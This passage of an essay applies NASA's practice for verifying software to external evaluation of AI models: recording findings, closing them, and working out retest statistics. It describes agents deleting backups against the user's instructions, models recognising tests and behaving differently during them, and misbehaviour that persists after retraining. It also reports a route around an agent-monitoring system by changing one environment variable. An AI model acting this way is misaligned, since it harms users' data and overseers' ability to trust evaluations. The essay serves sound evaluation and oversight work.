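The analyst who found the gap in FSW-412 could prove her point by citing SYS-031, which required the spacecraft to keep its battery charged. An AI evaluator may have no such requirement to cite, because no document sets out everything an AI model should do. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy". If the policy is only implicit, a developer can deny that the behaviour was wrong. An AI finding should therefore state the behaviour the evaluator expected and where that expectation comes from, such as the user's instruction or the developer's own usage policy.

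NASA has the same problem with its own AI. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* (Lin and Logsdon, 2026), a student poster mentored at the Goddard center, says that learned behaviour makes complete specifications and exhaustive testing impractical. It adds that evidence about a model does not automatically apply to the system that contains it. NIST also warns that models are often hard to break into parts that testers can evaluate separately.

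Model behaviour is also probabilistic, so a model can handle a request correctly ten times and wrongly the eleventh. One failure is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, but evaluators can conclude very little from a single success. This is partly offset because they can often repeat a test hundreds of times, which few spacecraft teams can do with real hardware.

Repairs are harder to contain in an AI model than in conventional software. When the project added an age check to build 15, the analyst could read the new code and choose tests based on it. Retraining changes numbers throughout a model, and nobody can list the functions it affects. A model trained to stop deleting backups might also start refusing to delete files that users want gone. The retraining may also fail. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research in which misbehaviour persisted through standard alignment training.

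Developers also keep changing the tools and permissions around a model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* summarises OpenAI's guidance that performance depends on this "harness" as well as on the model. A result for a model without web access may not hold once the model has a browser.

Evaluators often depend on the developer for access and sometimes for payment. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who need future work from a developer may soften their findings. They suggest rotating staff, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed. Fathom describes a proposal for pooled funding, with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. A pool would resemble the agency-wide account that pays for most of NASA's IV&V.

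### Recording, reviewing and rating a finding

NASA's individual records rely on numbered versions of documents and code, so both sides can look at the same thing. AI evaluation only partly follows this practice. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Such a report has the same weakness as a TIM that doesn't identify the draft the analyst read.

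The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and produces a machine-readable report that can go to several organisations at once. NASA had less need to share reports this way because a TIM concerns one project, but the same trick may defeat the safeguards of several companies' models. FLARE-AI is for systems already in use, so evaluators testing a model before release would need to add the test set-up, the number of runs and the number of failures. They would also need to give each finding its own identifier instead of describing several together in a summary.

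Peer review at NASA needs a second qualified analyst and a rule for when to involve one. Some AI evaluators probably do this already, but there appears to be no common rule. Their false alarms can have unfamiliar causes. For example, a grading program may misread a transcript, or a faulty test environment may make a forbidden action look permitted. In the Hugging Face investigation, there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. For a serious finding, a second person should read the original transcripts.

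Using another AI model as the reviewer would be cheaper than human review but less independent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* warns that a verifier may share the failure modes of the system it checks. It cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. Two models with similar training could likewise both treat a harmful action as acceptable. The main obstacle to human review is that few organisations are qualified to do it.

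Analysts need a defined mission to rate severity, because the rating depends on which capabilities are essential. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and deleting a backup may be a nuisance in a practice project but a disaster in a hospital. Evaluators could rate the worst realistic consequence among the uses that the developer permits, and name the use they assumed. Experts consulted by Longpre and colleagues also wanted ratings to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society.

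Evaluators should record the failure rate in a separate field, as NASA does with likelihood. Even a rate of 0.01 percent matters for a popular product, because it would produce 1,000 failures in 10 million tasks.

### Answering a finding and closing it

NASA requires IV&V for its largest and riskiest projects, so their managers can't refuse a review to avoid having to respond to its findings. AI evaluation mostly lacks both mandatory review and a duty to respond to findings.

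Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee accountable for the developer's response. The developer would publish the recommendations it intends to adopt and a plan for adopting them, then report its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body if other routes fail. This process would be more public than NASA's. It would be stronger if developers also had to explain each recommendation they rejected, as NASA asks projects to do when they reject an issue.

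A developer could accept these duties now in its contract with an evaluator or in its published safety framework. The framework may carry more weight in California, where large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. Illinois' SB 315 requires an annual outside audit of compliance with its requirements. Either route would make it easier to challenge a developer that doesn't respond, though neither guarantees a sensible response.

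To close an issue, NASA's analysts need agreed evidence, access to the changed artifact and time to examine it. NASA's standard defines "assess" to include tracking corrective actions to closure, so an evaluator who stops after sending a report has not finished the assessment. AISI's repeated tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards show that AI evaluators can also track corrective actions to closure when they have continuing access.

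Bodkin and colleagues give the most detailed procedure. Each finding that requires a remedy has an owner and a deadline. When the owner believes the remedy is complete, the auditors arrange a follow-up and write a report on it. The restrictions end when the record reaches the status "Remediation Verified", unless an appeal changes the finding first. Unlike "Closed", that status shows that someone checked the remedy. However, these audits test whether staff understand the work AI has done for them, so the auditors can check a remedy by interviewing people, whereas checking a change in a model's behaviour requires repeated tests.

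Time is the scarcer resource. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors at the second level and above would have deep access for months, long enough to follow a repair to completion. The three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra would rarely be enough to report a problem, wait for a new version and test it.

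NASA's closure check would work almost unchanged for findings about AI companies' ordinary software. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, was enough to route agent traffic around the monitoring. An evaluator could check a fix by reading the code, changing the setting again and seeing whether the monitor still receives the traffic.

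For mild findings, the developer could run the retest and the evaluator could examine its method and logs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of review a confirmatory assessment. Evaluators could run their own tests only for severe findings.

Accepted risks are the easiest to lose track of, because a developer can accept one just by releasing the model. Charnock and colleagues ask evaluators to list unaddressed recommendations in a public report each quarter, which is close to NASA's quarterly review of accepted risks. For AI, some changes should also trigger an immediate review. For example, if a developer accepts occasional file deletions because its agent works only on copies, that reason no longer holds once the agent gets access to the originals.

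### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 200 file clean-up tasks and tells it to keep the backups. The agent deletes them in 12 runs (6 percent). The developer retrains the model and asks the evaluator to close the finding.

If the retraining achieved nothing, each new run still has a 94 percent chance of being clean. The chance that every run in a retest is clean is therefore 0.94 multiplied by itself once for each run:

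20 runs: 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29, or 29 percent

50 runs: 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percent

A 20-run retest would pass an unrepaired model more than a quarter of the time.

The evaluator also needs to know how high the failure rate could be after a clean retest. The usual approach is to find the rate, p, at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time. For 300 runs:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

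After 300 clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than 5 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound.

| Clean runs | Chance that an unrepaired model passes | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.0% |
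| 300 | Less than 1 in 100 million | 1.0% |

The 50-run result is good evidence that the failure rate has fallen below 6 percent, but the rate could still be 5.8 percent, which would make the repair nearly useless. The original estimate is also uncertain, because twelve failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 10 percent. At 3 percent, an unrepaired model would pass all 50 runs about 22 percent of the time.

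Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to plan their audits. If a quarter of a company's research contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

These figures apply only to the model version, tools, instructions and kind of task tested. They also hold only if the runs are independent. An evaluator who runs 30 tasks ten times each has 300 results, but if the task largely determines whether the agent fails, the evidence is closer to that from 30 runs. The upper bound would then be about 9.5 percent.

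Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A model that still fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-run retest. If a developer submits five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 22 percent. The record should therefore include every failed retest.

Rare failures are also possible even when every test run is clean. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a million similar tasks would produce 10,000 deletions. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs, which may be practical for a short question but not for a task that takes an agent hours.

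### Why a retest needs fresh cases

The evaluator has to send the developer examples of the failure. The developer may train the model on them, which is a natural way to attempt a repair and not necessarily cheating. But the model may learn to handle those examples without learning the general rule.

Suppose the retraining fixes the agent's behavior only on the tasks in the report. If the evaluator repeats the original 200 tasks, the agent makes no mistakes and the upper bound on its failure rate appears to be 1.5 percent, but it still deletes backups 6 percent of the time on new tasks. Evaluators can avoid this error by keeping some cases private from the start and writing others after the repair. The new cases should differ in more than wording, for example in their folder structures and the reasons for the clean-up.

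In the safe-mode example, build 14 passed its first retest because the simulated star tracker behaved differently from the real one. An AI test can also differ from ordinary use, and the model may recognise from the difference that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to separate records of tests from records of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

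Li and colleagues measured whether a model could recognise a test when asked, which does not show that it would think about the question unprompted or act on the answer. Other experiments come closer to showing that recognition affects behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. In another 2025 study, cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem changed how a model represented being tested, and its compliance with harmful requests changed too.

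*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested while doing its tasks.

If a model doesn't say it is being tested, however, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they studied. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because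 the model so often said it was being tested.

The effect on behaviour probably varies between models, so evaluators should check for it in each retest. They can compare the failure rate in tests that are obviously tests with the rate in more realistic ones. Evaluators whom the developer gives access to the model's internals can also repeat Hua and colleagues' adjustment. After release, the developer's usage logs may show whether the behaviour is as rare with real users as it was in the retest.

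### A finding record for the example

This invented record follows the deleted backups from the first report to closure. It uses NASA's severity scale, where 1 is worst.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | EV-031: the agent deletes backups after an instruction to keep them |
| System tested | Model version 3.2, with file tools and no web access |
| Expected behaviour | Keep the backups, as the user's instruction and the developer's product guide both require |
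| Evidence | 12 failures in 200 runs; a second evaluator read all 12 transcripts and agreed |
| Severity | 2: permanent loss of business records. It falls to 3 while the product asks the user before every deletion |
| Disposition | Fix by retraining, due 14 April. Until then, the product asks before every deletion. Owner: head of agent safety |
| Why the developer's tests missed it | They measured whether the agent finished the task and did not check the backups |
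| Closure criteria | No deleted backups in 300 new tasks, with the question to the user switched off; at least 95 of 100 ordinary deletion requests completed |
| Retests | Version 3.3: 4 failures in 300 runs, not closed. Version 3.4: no failures in 300 new runs; 97 of 100 ordinary requests completed |
| Evaluator's confirmation | Fixed in version 3.4 for file clean-up without web access; 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent. Signed and dated by the lead evaluator |
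| Remaining risk | The developer's chief safety officer accepts a rate of up to 1 percent. Review every quarter, and whenever the model, tools or permissions change |

Version 3.3 shows why "improved" is a poor reason to close an issue. The failure rate had fallen from 6 percent to about 1.3 percent, but the agent was still destroying backups. The evaluator wrote another 300 tasks for version 3.4 because the developer had seen the four new failures.

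The retest includes ordinary requests to catch a repair that works by making the agent refuse to delete anything. It also switches off the temporary safeguard that asks the user for permission, so that the model can't pass just because users kept refusing.

The field on missed tests is based on NASA's practice of also asking software assurance staff to compare IV&V's findings with their own and work out why they missed some. For an AI developer, learning why its tests missed a failure may be more valuable than fixing that failure, because the same gap in testing could hide others.

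### The case against a formal process

A serious objection is that retests take time evaluators could spend on new tests. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to fall more heavily on evaluators than on developers, and they suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each company to reduce it. Letting developers retest mild findings themselves would also help. Advocates should be careful about promising savings, since the NASA record does not establish that IV&V saves more on repairs than it costs. OpenAI has described the Hugging Face incident as very costly, but a single incident doesn't show how many incidents a tracking process would prevent.

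Formal steps can also cause delay. A developer may replace a model before the evaluator has finished checking the last repair, so the record is correct but describes software no longer in use. Carrying open findings over to the next version would help, provided someone retests them there. It is harder to decide how far an open finding should hold up a release. Under the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, a failed audit pauses the release of every system that depends on the work. This creates a strong incentive to fix the problem, but a mistaken finding would delay all those releases too. NASA's arrangement, in which IV&V reports the open issue and a senior official decides, would be easier for companies to accept. To work the same way, it would need a decision-maker outside the team that built the model.

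Disclosing a detailed record could help attackers defeat a safeguard, and the record could also become evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If the process is voluntary, companies can avoid this legal risk by refusing to take part.

Most of the security problem could be solved by keeping the transcripts private while the public entry gives an identifier, severity, status and the date of the last retest. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive details but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would indicate whether a redaction affected the conclusions. They concede that developers will have to bear much of the legal and reputational risk. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause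 might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold the findings the record is meant to preserve. At a minimum, the public log should show that an evaluation took place and that the developer withdrew.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers may learn to write replies that satisfy the form without fixing anything. For example, "We have strengthened our safeguards" would fill the disposition field. NASA's rules don't prevent this either. Closure criteria agreed in advance help, because a vague reply can't meet a criterion such as reducing four failures to zero. The evaluator also needs the right to mark a reply inadequate and publish that status. Evaluators who fear losing access may be reluctant to use that right, so it would be more effective if developers couldn't choose a more agreeable evaluator for their next model.
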